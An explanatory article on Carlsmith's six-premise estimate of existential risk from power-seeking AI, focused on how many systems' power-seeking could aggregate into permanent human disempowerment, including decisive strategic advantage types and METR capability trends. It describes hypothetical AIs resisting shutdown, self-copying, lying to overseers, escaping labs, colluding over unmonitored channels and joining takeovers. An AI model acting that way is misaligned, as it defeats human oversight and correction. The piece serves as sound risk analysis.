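# How premise-by-premise estimates of AI power-seeking risk add up the effects of many systems

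## What is a premise decomposition of AI power-seeking risk?

In a premise decomposition, an author breaks an argument into steps, gives each step a probability assuming the earlier steps hold, and multiplies the probabilities to estimate how likely the conclusion is. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith applied this method to the worry that people will build AI systems more capable than themselves and permanently lose control of them. His report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk among other causes, estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070. An existential catastrophe is, loosely, an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures still open to human civilization.

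### Why an AI might seek power

People with very different aims want many of the same things. A cancer researcher and a property developer both need money, benefit from good equipment and friendly officials, and have to stay alive to finish their work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such things convergent instrumental goals, meaning goals that help achieve a wide range of other goals. His list, which Carlsmith adopts, includes self-preservation, keeping one's present goals intact, greater cognitive ability, better technology and more resources. An AI could end up pursuing these without craving power or wishing people harm. If it plans well and its model of the world includes the fact that its operators can switch it off, it can work out that being switched off would stop it from achieving its goals.

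In a crude example from around 2019, OpenAI trained two teams of simple agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The trainers rewarded hiders only for staying out of sight and seekers only for spotting them. Neither team earned a reward for touching the objects, but the hiders still learned to drag the ramps into their own room and lock them down before the seekers could use them. Carlsmith cautions that it is unclear how much planning the agents did, and that the trainers were not trying to discourage the behavior.

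Most software could never act on incentives like these, so the argument concerns a particular class of machine. An *APS system*, in Carlsmith's term, has three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** It outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** It makes plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world, and carries them out.
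- **Strategic awareness.** Its model of the world is good enough to represent what gaining or keeping power over people would lead to.

AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, plans in this sense, but it has no strategic awareness because it models only the Go board.

An AI's behavior is *misaligned* when its designers did not intend it and the system's objectives caused it. A misaligned AI resembles an employee who cleverly embezzles from the company, rather than one who gives a bad presentation, because the embezzler is competent but has the wrong aims. *Misaligned power-seeking* is an AI's unintended effort to gain or keep power, arising from problems with its objectives. For example, the AI might copy itself to outside computers, acquire money, lie to its overseers or resist shutdown. Carlsmith singles this out from other AI accidents because the AI actively works against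 attempts to fix the damage, whereas nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not adapt to the cleanup.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power helps with many goals but denies that much follows from this. Money would help him with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs the much stronger claim that AI agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Carlsmith (2021) had already given a partial answer. Most people do not try to found a billion-dollar company, because it takes huge effort and is unlikely to succeed, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. On this view, people often hold back from seeking power because it is hard to get, and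 a very capable AI may find it easy to get.

That answer addresses the difficulty of gaining power better than it addresses scruples. Whether AI systems will have scruples that hold when power is easy to gain depends on how training goes, and Carlsmith does not assume the worst about training. He makes the difficulty of alignment a separate premise and gives it a probability below 50%. A reader who agrees with Thorstad can therefore keep the argument's structure and assign that premise a lower probability.

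*Disempowerment* is the permanent loss of power by nearly all humans, to one AI or to many. *Correction* means that humans notice misaligned power-seeking and stop or reverse it. Sometimes this would be easy, as when a lab sees that a system tried to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. It would be much harder if the system had already copied itself onto an unknown number of machines around the world. In a *unipolar* world, a single agent dominates, while in a *multipolar* world, several agents have comparable power. Disempowerment is possible in both.

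### The six premises

Here is the argument in plain words, with the credences (subjective probabilities) that Carlsmith gave in April 2021. Each credence assumes that all the premises above it are true. The last column shows the running product of the credences.

| Premise | Credence | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
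| 2. There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Building APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Some of this power-seeking grows, in aggregate, until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% |
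| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5.1% |

Written out, the sum is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

Carlsmith puts the incentives premise at 80%, mostly because he thinks planning and awareness are useful for work people want done, like running a company or designing policy. The other 20% covers the chance that collections of narrow tools do that work just as well. On alignment, he expects it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power in any physically possible situation. He is much less sure how hard it is to avoid power-seeking in the situations a system will actually meet, since operators can limit those, and this uncertainty keeps his credence at 40%.

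The trillion dollars of damage in the fourth premise is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina and a sixteenth of one estimate of what Covid-19 cost the United States, so people have already experienced a disaster at least that large. Carlsmith's doubt about the premise rests largely on what he calls warning shots, smaller failures in weaker systems that should prompt people to act before the losses get that large. He admits he has thought little about the sixth premise.

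The two credences of 40% do most of the cutting. Double either one and the final figure doubles too.

### Why each premise assumes the ones before it

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. The chance that a randomly chosen adult is in a hospital bed tonight is small; the chance given that the adult broke a hip this morning is large. For any two claims A and B, the probability that both are true is the probability of A times the probability of B given A:

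P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The rule extends to any number of claims, as long as each new probability is conditional on all the earlier claims being true. The claims do not need to be independent. Carlsmith explained in *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, a talk from March 2022, that conditioning on the earlier claims makes it valid to multiply the probabilities.

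Forgetting the conditions can badly distort the final estimate. Carlsmith's credences in the table imply about a 14% chance that the first four premises are all true. Suppose someone entered that 14% in the fourth row instead of 65%, because it seemed like the overall chance of rogue AI causing a trillion dollars of damage. This would count the doubts about feasibility, incentives and alignment twice, and the final figure would drop from 5% to about 1%. The fourth credence is as high as 65% because it assumes that people already have strong reasons to build APS systems and that dangerous ones are much easier to make than safe ones.

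In an appendix, Carlsmith compresses the argument into three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy (35%), and deployed misaligned systems disempower humans on a catastrophic scale (20%). The product is again about 5%. His credence in the alignment premise is 35% instead of 40% because the short version doesn't assume strong incentives, and without them he expects fewer misaligned systems to look worth deploying. Thorstad lists the six premises as unconditional claims, which suits a discussion of whether they are true, but multiplying their probabilities requires restoring the conditions.

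The inputs may be poor even if the arithmetic is valid. It is hard to fully imagine a world where four uncertain things have already happened, and reviewers have raised doubts about multiplying so many steps.

### How firm the 5% is

Carlsmith calls his own estimate of the risk unstable. It came to roughly 1% when he used low-end values for all the premises and roughly 40% when he used high-end values. Even his central estimate moved between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind that day.

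Carlsmith's overall estimate also rose soon after publication. In the 2022 talk, he said that he had become more worried, especially about premises two through five, and that his estimate was now above 10%, though he had not pinned down the new numbers. A note added to the report in May 2022 gives the same figure. The move from 5% to 10% need not reflect a large change of mind. If each of those four credences rises by a fifth (80% to 96%, 40% to 48%, 65% to 78%, 40% to 48%), the product is just under 11%. Small shifts in the same direction compound quickly when credences are multiplied, which is a reason to treat the total as a rough guide to the level of concern.

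Carlsmith regards the product as a lower bound because it estimates the chance that all six premises are true, and AI power-seeking could end in catastrophe even if some are false. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive to do so. A lab might release a dangerous system by accident, however unattractive it looked. Systems that fall short of the APS definition might also seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. He excludes catastrophes that do not center on misaligned power-seeking, such as AI that hands control to the wrong people. The bound depends on the credences, so a reader who thinks 40% is far too high for alignment difficulty will get a lower one.

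Carlsmith gave a later, broader estimate when he moved to the AI company Anthropic in November 2025. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future in the double digits. He gave no time frame and did not re-estimate the six premises, so this figure is not an updated product of their probabilities.

### The first premise in December 2026

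The premise about timing is the most out of date. In 2021 the notable language model was OpenAI's GPT-3, and Carlsmith could not tell whether systems like it planned at all. He based his 65% estimate partly on a 2020 forecasting model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, which put the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at somewhat over 65%.

AI agents now complete long professional tasks. Their ability to do so is usually measured by the 50% time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, defines in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* as the length of task, in hours of work for a human expert, that a model should complete half the time. METR published new results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent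 models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length has been doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

Forecasters who follow AI progress closely have also underestimated it. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best time horizon on software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March a model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative.

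The horizon measures how hard a task is, and the tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Performance is weaker where success is harder to check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR had models design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. It is therefore still debatable whether today's agents meet the whole APS definition. But the 2021 estimate of a 35% chance that nobody will be able to build such a system before 2070 is out of date. If the first credence is raised to 100% and the other five stay the same, the product rises from about 5% to about 8%.

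With timing largely set aside, more of the disagreement is about the later premises. The fourth premise already adds up damage across systems, but humanity could absorb and recover from a trillion-dollar loss. In the fifth premise, the aggregation step, Carlsmith adds together the power-seeking of many systems and asks whether the total is enough to take power from humanity for good.

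## What has to add up for humanity to be disempowered?

In Carlsmith's wording of the fourth premise, misaligned systems are "collectively causing" more than $1 trillion of damage. A single disaster could reach that total, as could two thousand separate incidents costing $600 million each. In the aggregation step, he writes that some "of this power-seeking will scale (in aggregate)" until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. He adds up the damage in dollars but gives no unit for adding up the power-seeking.

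Some summaries of the premise leave out the words in parentheses. Thorstad restates it as "This problem will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity", which is close to Carlsmith's wording in his abstract. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes a table that pairs the premise with the review's own claim that misaligned power-seeking will lead to permanent human disempowerment. Both are fair summaries, but someone who has read only a short version may picture a single AI growing until it rules the world, and then estimate the probability of that narrower event.

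### Three readings of "in aggregate"

The phrase could mean at least three things. The *harms* may add up, so that the damage in the fourth premise grows until civilization is in ruins. The *power* may add up, so that misaligned systems together hold nearly all of it. Or the *attempts* may add up, so that if enough AIs try to take over the world, one eventually succeeds. In some simple cases, whether humanity has lost power depends on which reading is used.

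| Case | If harms add up | If power adds up | If one attempt must succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs cause $50 trillion of damage, then people shut them all down and rebuild | Possibly | No | No |
| One AI holds 99% of power and humans hold 1% | Only if it did great damage | Yes | Yes |
| Ten rival AIs hold 9.9% each and humans hold 1% | Only if they did great damage | Yes | No |

The amount of damage done is a poor guide to who holds power. A war could destroy half the factories on Earth and leave people in charge of the rest. Conversely, Carlsmith points out that an AI's main route to power might be peaceful, such as supplying goods and services that people are glad to pay for. Control of much of the economy could then change hands with hardly any damage.

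The arithmetic is different if we count attempts at takeover. Suppose a hundred AIs each have an independent 1% chance of taking over the world. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Carlsmith worries that small risks from individual deployments build up over time. But his premise also covers a world where humans lose power though no AI has any chance of ruling, as in the last row of the table. The loss may come "at the hands of one AI system, or many", and "what matters is whether *humans* have been left out".

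Two other passages in Carlsmith's report support the reading that power is what has to add up. He writes that humans could end up disempowered *relative to* the AIs they built, either because those AIs are capable enough or because enough of them fail. He also admits that some systems that meet his bar for advanced capability might not be very threatening "on their own (or even in aggregate)". Here, "in aggregate" refers to the combined threat from a group of systems, however weak each one is.

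As a formula, let h be the human share of power and let a₁, a₂, …, aₙ be the shares of the n misaligned AIs:

h + a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = 1

Humanity has lost power if h falls to almost nothing and stays there. An h of 1% can mean that the other 99% belongs to one AI, to ten with 9.9% each or to a thousand with 0.099% each. The AIs can be allies, enemies or strangers, since the equation has no term for their relations. Those relations could still affect how likely humans are to end up with 1%. Whether Carlsmith tacitly relies on the AIs cooperating to bring that about is a separate question.

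An AI's power counts as human power if the AI uses it as people intend. This includes the power of aligned systems that people might use to fight misaligned ones. If a company puts an AI in charge of its purchasing, that power still counts as human as long as the company can take the job back. If the AI would successfully resist, its power counts toward human disempowerment, because misaligned power-seeking includes keeping power as well as gaining it. Since Carlsmith writes of "~all" humans, the premise could still be true if a few collaborators kept some influence.

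### A small share of a growing total

AIs can gain power without taking it from people. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) distinguishes *power over* someone, the ability to get them to do things they otherwise wouldn't, from *power to* do things in the world. A researcher who cures cancer and gets rich can do more than before, and so can the patients. The AIs in Carlsmith's argument seek power as a means to their goals, which makes it *power to*. It doesn't automatically follow that humans lose power when AIs gain it, and Bales thinks people who worry about AI takeover have neglected this step.

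Suppose people control 90 units of resources and misaligned AIs control 10. The human holdings stay flat while the AI holdings double every year. After ten years the AIs have 10,240 units, and the human share has fallen from 90% to under 1%, although nobody took anything from anyone. Have these people lost power? It depends on which kind of disempowerment one has in mind, and Bales distinguishes three:

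- **Domination.** AIs have illegitimate power over people.
- **Incapacitation.** People can no longer build good lives for themselves, for example because they cannot get food or shelter.
- **Disenfranchisement.** Humans have lost their influence over the direction of civilization.

In the example, people can feed and house themselves as well as ever, but they have very little say in civilization's future. The human share in the formula is therefore closest to a measure of disenfranchisement.

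A low share can also leave people destitute. Bales notes that if enough AIs each took a modest quantity of resources, too little might be left for humans, much as a plague of locusts can strip an area of vegetation. This could happen without any one AI controlling the others.

Bales also describes a milder extreme, in which humans keep most of Earth and flourish there while AIs take the rest of the Milky Way. He calls this disenfranchisement but leaves it somewhat open whether it is also disempowerment, partly because the answer may depend on how undesirable the situation is. If only the human share counts, the aggregation step is true in this scenario. Carlsmith's sixth premise covers whether the outcome is also a catastrophe, which depends a good deal on what the AIs do with the galaxy. A reader who expects outcomes like this one, in which the AIs use the galaxy well, might give that premise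 a probability below Carlsmith's 95%.

### The chimpanzee analogy

In a 2022 talk, Carlsmith used chimpanzees as an example of losing power to a group. No single human took over, he said, but humans as a whole dominate chimpanzees. The chimpanzees' share of power is close to zero even though human power is divided among eight billion people.

Humans' dominance over chimpanzees is good evidence that a group can dominate another species without having a ruler, but much weaker evidence that humans will end up where the chimpanzees are. Chimpanzees did not design humans, couldn't examine early humans for dangerous tendencies, and had no way to switch one off. So the analogy leaves out correction, humanity's main hope at this stage of the argument. Carlsmith makes much the same objection himself, noting that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution on purpose, whereas people will control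 many aspects of how they build AIs.

Carlsmith has other doubts about the analogy with humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are much smarter than mice but never controlled their fate, so a gap in intelligence doesn't guarantee control. A lone human with no education or tools would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Human dominance seems to owe a lot to groups, culture and accumulated technology, but AIs wouldn't have to start from nothing, since, as he notes, they can also form groups and use technology.

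A different chimpanzee story in Carlsmith's report fits AI better. Scientists engineer chimps that are smarter than people, keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. The chimps don't care about being helpful, but with the right incentives they will design vaccines, invent clean energy technology and devise military strategies. Then a pandemic breaks out and people want the vaccine. Politicians who consult the chimps beat those who don't. As more people use them, the chimps gain influence outside the laboratory, and some get opportunities to seize power.

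In this story, the humans start with advantages that the wild chimpanzees lacked, because they made the new species, watch it and control its food. They give up some of that control through their own choices, many of which look sensible at the time. But Carlsmith tells the story to explain why people would use risky systems at all, and it stops when the chimps have reason to seek power. It doesn't cover whether people could round them up again, which is the question for the aggregation step.

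### From some misaligned systems to nearly all of the best ones

Carlsmith comes closest to describing how many AIs could add up to disempowerment in a passage on competition for power. He calls the human position "tenuous" if two conditions hold:

- Basically all of the most capable APS systems are seeking power in misaligned ways.
- Those systems drive and control most of the world's scientific, technological and economic growth.

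He thinks this holds however quickly AI capabilities rose beforehand. The growth condition matters because whoever controls most of the growth tends to end up with most of the total, as the AIs did in the example where their holdings doubled every year. "Tenuous" is weaker than "lost", so humans in this position might still find a way out.

The fourth premise falls well short of these conditions, since it requires only that *some* deployed systems seek power and do a trillion dollars of damage. It would be true in a world with a thousand highly capable AIs where ten turn on their operators, break into banks and power grids, and cause $1.5 trillion of damage. But if the other 990 go on doing what people want, and many of them help to hunt down the ten, misaligned AIs may hold only a percent or two of the power.

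Several things could close the gap, including *correlation*, which means that AIs fail in similar ways because of a common cause, whether or not they have any contact with each other. The difficulty of alignment is already a premise at this stage of the argument, and if one lab struggles with it, others probably will too. A widespread technical problem could therefore produce several hundred misaligned systems instead of ten, without any of them recruiting the others.

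Competition could also leave the most capable systems misaligned. An *alignment tax* is the extra cost or lost capability of building an aligned system instead of a riskier one. If the tax is high, careful developers fall behind, and Carlsmith suggests that the most powerful systems might increasingly end up with the least cautious people. His first condition concerns only the most capable systems, so it could hold even if the great majority of AIs behave well. If the ten misaligned systems in the thousand are middling ones that manage warehouses, humanity suffers but recovers, whereas both conditions hold if those ten are far ahead of the other 990 and run most of the world's research and industry.

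Competition doesn't have to cause a race to the bottom on safety. Carlsmith points out that drug companies also gain from being first to market but have avoided such a race, possibly because of regulation, legal liability and market pressure. How far the same forces would restrain AI developers is an empirical question.

The aggregation step could also come true without the two conditions being met. A single extraordinarily capable AI could take power while every other system stayed aligned. The premise covers this case because the total effect can come from one system.

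### Permanence when AIs come and go

The loss of power also has to be permanent. If a single AI dominates the world, this presumably means that it or its chosen successors stay in control. If there are many AIs, no individual system has to last, just as chimpanzees have not regained power when human empires have fallen. Suppose AI A holds 60% of power, AI B holds 39% and humans hold 1%. B destroys A and takes its share. A new AI, C, then seizes half of B's power, and some years later a fourth AI replaces both B and C. None of the original AIs remain, but the human share has been 1% throughout.

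Turnover among AIs could help humans regain power if the power one AI lost went to people instead of its rivals, but people cannot count on this. Turnover also makes correction harder, because shutting down one misaligned system does little lasting good if developers keep building new ones with the same flaws. Carlsmith therefore wants people to correct the problem and keep it from coming back. He thinks that will probably require dealing with an underlying cause, such as the difficulty of alignment or the number of people in a position to take the risk.

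Some forms of disempowerment might be temporary. Bales describes a "Goldilocks zone" in which an AI is strong enough to overpower people but weak enough to want their labor or fear their resistance. An AI that grew beyond this zone might lose interest in people and leave them alone. If people then regained control of civilization, the aggregation step would be false, even if they had suffered in the meantime. If the AI ignored them but kept running nearly everything, people would not have regained control, and the step could still be true.

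The premise is hard to check because it requires the loss of power to be permanent. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. But people who had lost power by 2070 could not observe whether they would ever get it back.

### Why Carlsmith says 40%

Carlsmith directly explains his 2021 estimate of 40% in only a few sentences. His main reason for doubt is that a trillion dollars of damage falls far short of disempowering everyone. By the figures he cites, the Chernobyl nuclear accident cost about $770 billion, so the fourth premise requires a disaster only about 30% larger. He doesn't think the power-seeking behind such a disaster would necessarily spread to the whole world, especially if AI capabilities rise slowly.

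The distance between the two premises is hard to judge because one is stated in dollars of damage and the other in human loss of power. A trillion dollars of damage could come from a few systems that people quickly shut down, with almost no lasting shift in power, or it could be a side effect of AIs taking over much of the economy.

Carlsmith gives more reasons to think that humans could contain the problem. An AI that outperforms the best individual experts may still lose to the best human organizations, particularly if those organizations have aligned AIs. Manufacturing and large-scale research need infrastructure that is hard to hide. Serious failures would also provoke a response, perhaps ranging from product recalls and new regulations to global bans on some automated systems. People have held back from tempting technologies before. Carlsmith thinks that in 1950 he would have predicted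 more nuclear proliferation than the world had seen by 2021, and he notes that people have refrained from cloning humans.

On the other hand, a world where the fifth premise holds has already handled things badly, since whatever warnings people had did not prevent a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith calls the outlook at that point "dire". He compares it with climate change, which has kept getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on warming in the 1980s. When a member of his 2022 audience suggested that Covid-19 had taught people to prepare for worse pandemics, Carlsmith was not much reassured. People he knew who worked on preventing the next pandemic had found governments' response disappointing.

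Even so, his credence of 40% means he thought humans would more likely than not keep or regain control. His 14% chance of reaching the trillion-dollar disaster includes roughly an 8% chance that humanity then avoids permanent disempowerment and a 5% chance that it doesn't. He doesn't divide the 5%, so it covers both a single AI that takes over and many AIs that together leave humans with almost nothing.

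## In what ways could several AIs overpower humanity?

Three years after his report, Carlsmith (2024) separated several of the cases that his fifth premise combines, though he gave none of them a probability. His essay, *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, responds to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's worry that people must align a dangerous AI correctly on the first try, because a failure would kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from it.

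Carlsmith uses the idea of a *decisive strategic advantage* (DSA) to work out when that first try would come. An AI or set of AIs has a DSA if they would succeed in disempowering humanity if they tried. Bostrom's original definition, quoted in Carlsmith's February 2025 essay, describes a single agent with enough of a lead to "achieve complete world domination".

AIs can hold a DSA and never use it. The soldiers of most countries could probably overthrow the government if enough of them tried on the same day, and most never try. But once AIs hold a DSA, humans are relying on the AIs' motives, because the AIs' lack of ability no longer protects anyone. The probability of disaster therefore has two parts:

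P(disaster) = P(AIs gain a DSA) × P(enough of them act on it | they have it)

### The four types

| Type of DSA | Definition | What must happen for disaster | How avoidable Carlsmith thinks it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | A single AI agent would succeed in taking over if it tried, with no help from other AIs. | That agent tries. | Avoidable if the rest of the world stays powerful enough relative to each AI. |
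| Coordination | Some set of AI agents would succeed if they coordinated to take over, and they are able to coordinate. | All of them try, and they coordinate. | Harder to avoid than a unilateral DSA, because people will probably use AI agents to restrain one another. |
| Short-term correlation | Nearly all humans would lose power if every AI in some set made a problematic bid for power within a relatively short period, even with no coordination among them. | All of them seek power within that period. | Harder still, because preventing coordination is not enough. |
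| Long-term correlation | The same, but within a relatively long period. | All of them seek power within the longer period. | Easier than the short-term type, because people have more time to notice and correct each case. |

An AI could gain a *unilateral* DSA if, for example, a lab's newest model improved itself until its hacking and weapons design were years ahead of every government's defenses. Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent any AI from ever reaching this position. They could keep power widely spread, including power exercised through other AIs, and keep improving defensive technology. This would be difficult if one AI could pull ahead very quickly or started out far ahead.

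A *coordination* DSA could arise in a government that uses one AI agent to catch hackers, a second to supervise the first, and several more to run its air defenses. None of them could take over alone, because the others would stop it, but if they all joined forces, humans would have little left to stop them with. Carlsmith thinks that if AI development continues unabated, people will probably reach a point where only powerful AI agents can hold back another powerful AI agent. Software that isn't an agent and tools whose properties people can verify could do some of the guarding, but he finds the problem worryingly hard to avoid.

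Even then, the guards and the guarded AI don't have a coordination DSA unless they can coordinate, which might require channels that their overseers don't monitor. Carlsmith considers blocking such channels a potentially important defense against AIs that are only somewhat superhuman, but much less promising against far more capable agents. A skeptical commenter on *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* pointed out that nobody worries about Siri coordinating to give everyone wrong directions to the grocery store, though millions of people depend on phones to find their way. The example shows that dependence alone doesn't create a DSA, but it is weak evidence about agents that can plan and communicate.

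In Carlsmith's example of *correlation*, agent A escapes from a lab and copies itself across server farms in one country. Agent B later does something similar in another country, perhaps without knowing that A exists. The two might even be fighting each other for power. If enough escapes like these happened within a few days, humans might be unable to contain them all, in which case the AIs would have had a *short-term correlation* DSA.

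If the escapes come six months apart, humans might have dealt with A completely before B begins. If a series of escapes at that slower pace would still leave humans without power, the AIs have a *long-term correlation* DSA. Carlsmith thinks this type is easier to prevent but more worrying where it exists, since the AIs don't have to misbehave at nearly the same time. He admits that calling either correlation type a "strategic" advantage stretches the term, because the AIs may have no common strategy.

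None of the four types has a sharp threshold. As Carlsmith acknowledges, a takeover attempt succeeds with some probability, so successive AIs may have steadily better odds without there being a moment when one of them "gets" a DSA. A commenter who posts as titotal raised a similar problem with the phrase "first critical try", asking whether a try becomes critical when the AI's chance of winning passes 50%, 90% or 99%. titotal added that an AI could misjudge its own chances. It might reveal itself too early out of overconfidence, or pass up a real opportunity out of excessive caution and leave people with a false sense of safety.

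### Vulnerable earlier, but to a rarer event

AIs could have a correlation DSA long before any one of them could take over alone. Suppose ten AIs are in use and humans can contain up to four rogue AIs at a time. If five tried to seize power in the same month, humans could not contain them all, so the ten AIs already have a short-term correlation DSA even though no single AI is close to ruling the world.

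However, the disaster now requires five AIs to misbehave together. If each of the ten AIs has an independent 10% chance of seeking power in a given month, the chance that five or more do so in the same month is about 0.16%, or one in 600. If one AI had a unilateral DSA and the same 10% chance of acting on it, the risk that month would be 10%. The risk from the ten AIs would also be 10% if they shared a flaw that made them either all misbehave or all behave. The risk therefore depends as much on how closely the AIs' failures are linked as on how often each one fails.

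The AIs' incentives may also differ. In his 2025 essay, Carlsmith points out that an AI that could take over very easily has little reason to fear failure. One of the ten AIs in the example has much more to fear, because it will probably lose unless at least four others act at about the same time. A bid for world power is therefore less attractive to it, but it may still want something much smaller, such as control of a few data centers, which it could get even if it had no chance of ruling. Five successful grabs of that size might leave humans with almost nothing, depending on what the AIs took.

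Carlsmith treats a single AI with a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) as an extreme version of what he calls *global vulnerability conditions*. In these conditions, humans keep power only because AIs choose not to seek it, because people actively restrict what AIs can do, or both. He thinks these conditions are much harder to avoid than the single-AI case if AI development continues unabated.

### Are a thousand copies one agent or many?

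It depends on what the copies want. In a footnote to the 2024 essay, Carlsmith counts a set of running AIs as a single agent if they meet two conditions:

- They are working toward the same consequences in the world, specified impartially, meaning without reference to which copy benefits.
- They belong to the same lineage, for example as copies of one model, as updates that preserve its goals, or as new AIs that it trained to share those goals.

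If a thousand copies of a model all want the world to contain as many solved math problems as possible, they are one agent, and they have a unilateral DSA if they could take over together. If each copy instead wants to keep *itself* running, they are a thousand agents with conflicting goals, even though their code is identical. Carlsmith compares this with human clones, who count as "you" in this sense if you are altruistic but not if you are selfish. Your friend Bob is a separate agent even if he shares your altruistic values, and so are AIs from different labs that happen to have similar goals.

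Carlsmith says he hasn't worked this definition out in detail and that his discussion should mostly hold under other ways of counting. The label can still mislead people about safety. A company that limits what each copy can do might conclude that no AI could win alone, but if the thousand copies share an impartial goal, the company needs to consider their combined power. It may also be unable to tell how many agents it has, because the count depends on goals that nobody can read directly.

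Copies that count as a single agent in this sense can still fail to coordinate. Carlsmith's August 2024 notes, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, explain that copies with the same goals don't have to bargain over who gets the resulting power, but they still have to agree on timing, keep their plans secret and tell consistent lies. Two copies in separate data centers could ruin each other's plans by acting on different days. The notes are somewhat inconsistent here, since they state that all uncoordinated takeovers involve more than one AI system, but also that copies making up a single system could take over without coordinating. How many agents there are and whether they coordinate are best treated as separate questions.

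### Taking advantage of someone else's disorder

If an AI seizes some servers while humans are busy fighting another AI, the two AIs' power grabs are correlated because one made the other easier, even if the AIs did not coordinate. Similarly, a burglar who robs a shop because a blackout has turned off the alarms is not an accomplice of whoever caused the blackout, unless the two had an arrangement.

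The harder case is when the second AI joins the first. Carlsmith describes an "AI rebellion" in which other misaligned agents see the first one move, expect it to win and help it in the hope of sharing the spoils. He says this blurs the line between coordinated and uncoordinated takeovers, but resembles an uncoordinated one in that the AIs need not have communicated beforehand. One could also say that the takeover starts uncoordinated and becomes coordinated when the others join. Either way, blocking every private channel between the AIs would not prevent it, because the others could learn of the rebellion from the news.

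Carlsmith thinks it highly unlikely that many AIs would seek power at the same moment without coordinating. Another commenter on the essay doubted this, because almost any outside event could prompt a large group of agents to act as soon as they noticed it. If each AI had separately chosen to act on that event, their timing could look like a conspiracy even though they had never agreed on a plan.

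### When separate grabs for power add up

Carlsmith doesn't say how long a "relatively short" or "relatively long" period is. His six-month example suggests comparing the period with the time humans need to regain full control. If people completely undo each power grab before the next, the AIs' gains never accumulate, however many attempts there are. If B starts while A still holds some of its gains, humans are in a weaker position against B than they were against A.

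For the ten AIs from earlier, the risk depends heavily on how long humans take to undo a grab. If humans undo every grab by the end of the month in which it happens, the chance that five or more AIs overwhelm them in at least one month of a given year is about 2%. If undoing a grab takes more than a year, grabs from different months add up. Each AI then has a 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%, chance of making at least one grab during the year, and the chance that five or more do so is about 96%.

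The AIs' failures in this example are statistically independent, so "long-term correlation" is a slightly misleading name. This kind of disaster can happen without a common cause if humans are slow enough to correct each failure. The 96% is also too pessimistic for real life. After the second or third grab, people would presumably withdraw some of the remaining AIs or watch them more closely, so the monthly 10% would fall.

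### One probability for four routes

The words "in aggregate" in the aggregation step cover all four types, because only the human share of power counts, not how the AIs came to hold the rest. Carlsmith's 40% from 2021 is therefore a blend. If we sort every possible case of disempowerment under the route by which it happens, and count none of them twice, the premise's probability is a sum:

P(premise 5) = P(unilateral) + P(coordination) + P(short-term correlation) + P(long-term correlation)

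Each term is conditional on the first four premises, as before. Carlsmith has never published values for the terms, and very different values can give the same total. One reader might assign 30 percentage points to takeover by a single AI and 10 to the other routes, while another assigns 10 and 30. Both would enter 40% in the table. But a safeguard that stopped every takeover by a single AI and changed nothing else would lower the first reader's estimate to 10% and the second's only to 30%.

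Real safeguards would probably change more than one term. Surrounding Agent A with Agents B, C and D to stop it from winning alone reduces the unilateral term but may increase the coordination term. A reader who expects no single AI to get far ahead has a reason to lower the 40%. How far to lower it depends on how much of the 40% came from a single AI winning alone, and on whether no AI gets ahead because many AIs hold one another in check.

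### Losing control without a decisive advantage

Some commenters doubted that AIs would need a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). Linch, replying to Carlsmith on the Effective Altruism Forum, imagined that people make unaligned AIs integral to the world economy, perhaps before any AI could stage a coup, and notice the mistake only when it is too late to reverse. Linch added that clever, amoral people often get resources from others by ordinary means, such as payday loans, casinos and warranties on small items, and that AIs might do the same.

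Much of this fits Carlsmith's categories. If the AIs in the economy are misaligned, steadily gather resources and can't be removed, their separate efforts add up over a long period, which is what long-term correlation describes. But Linch's example shows that the decision that matters can come well before the advantage is visible.

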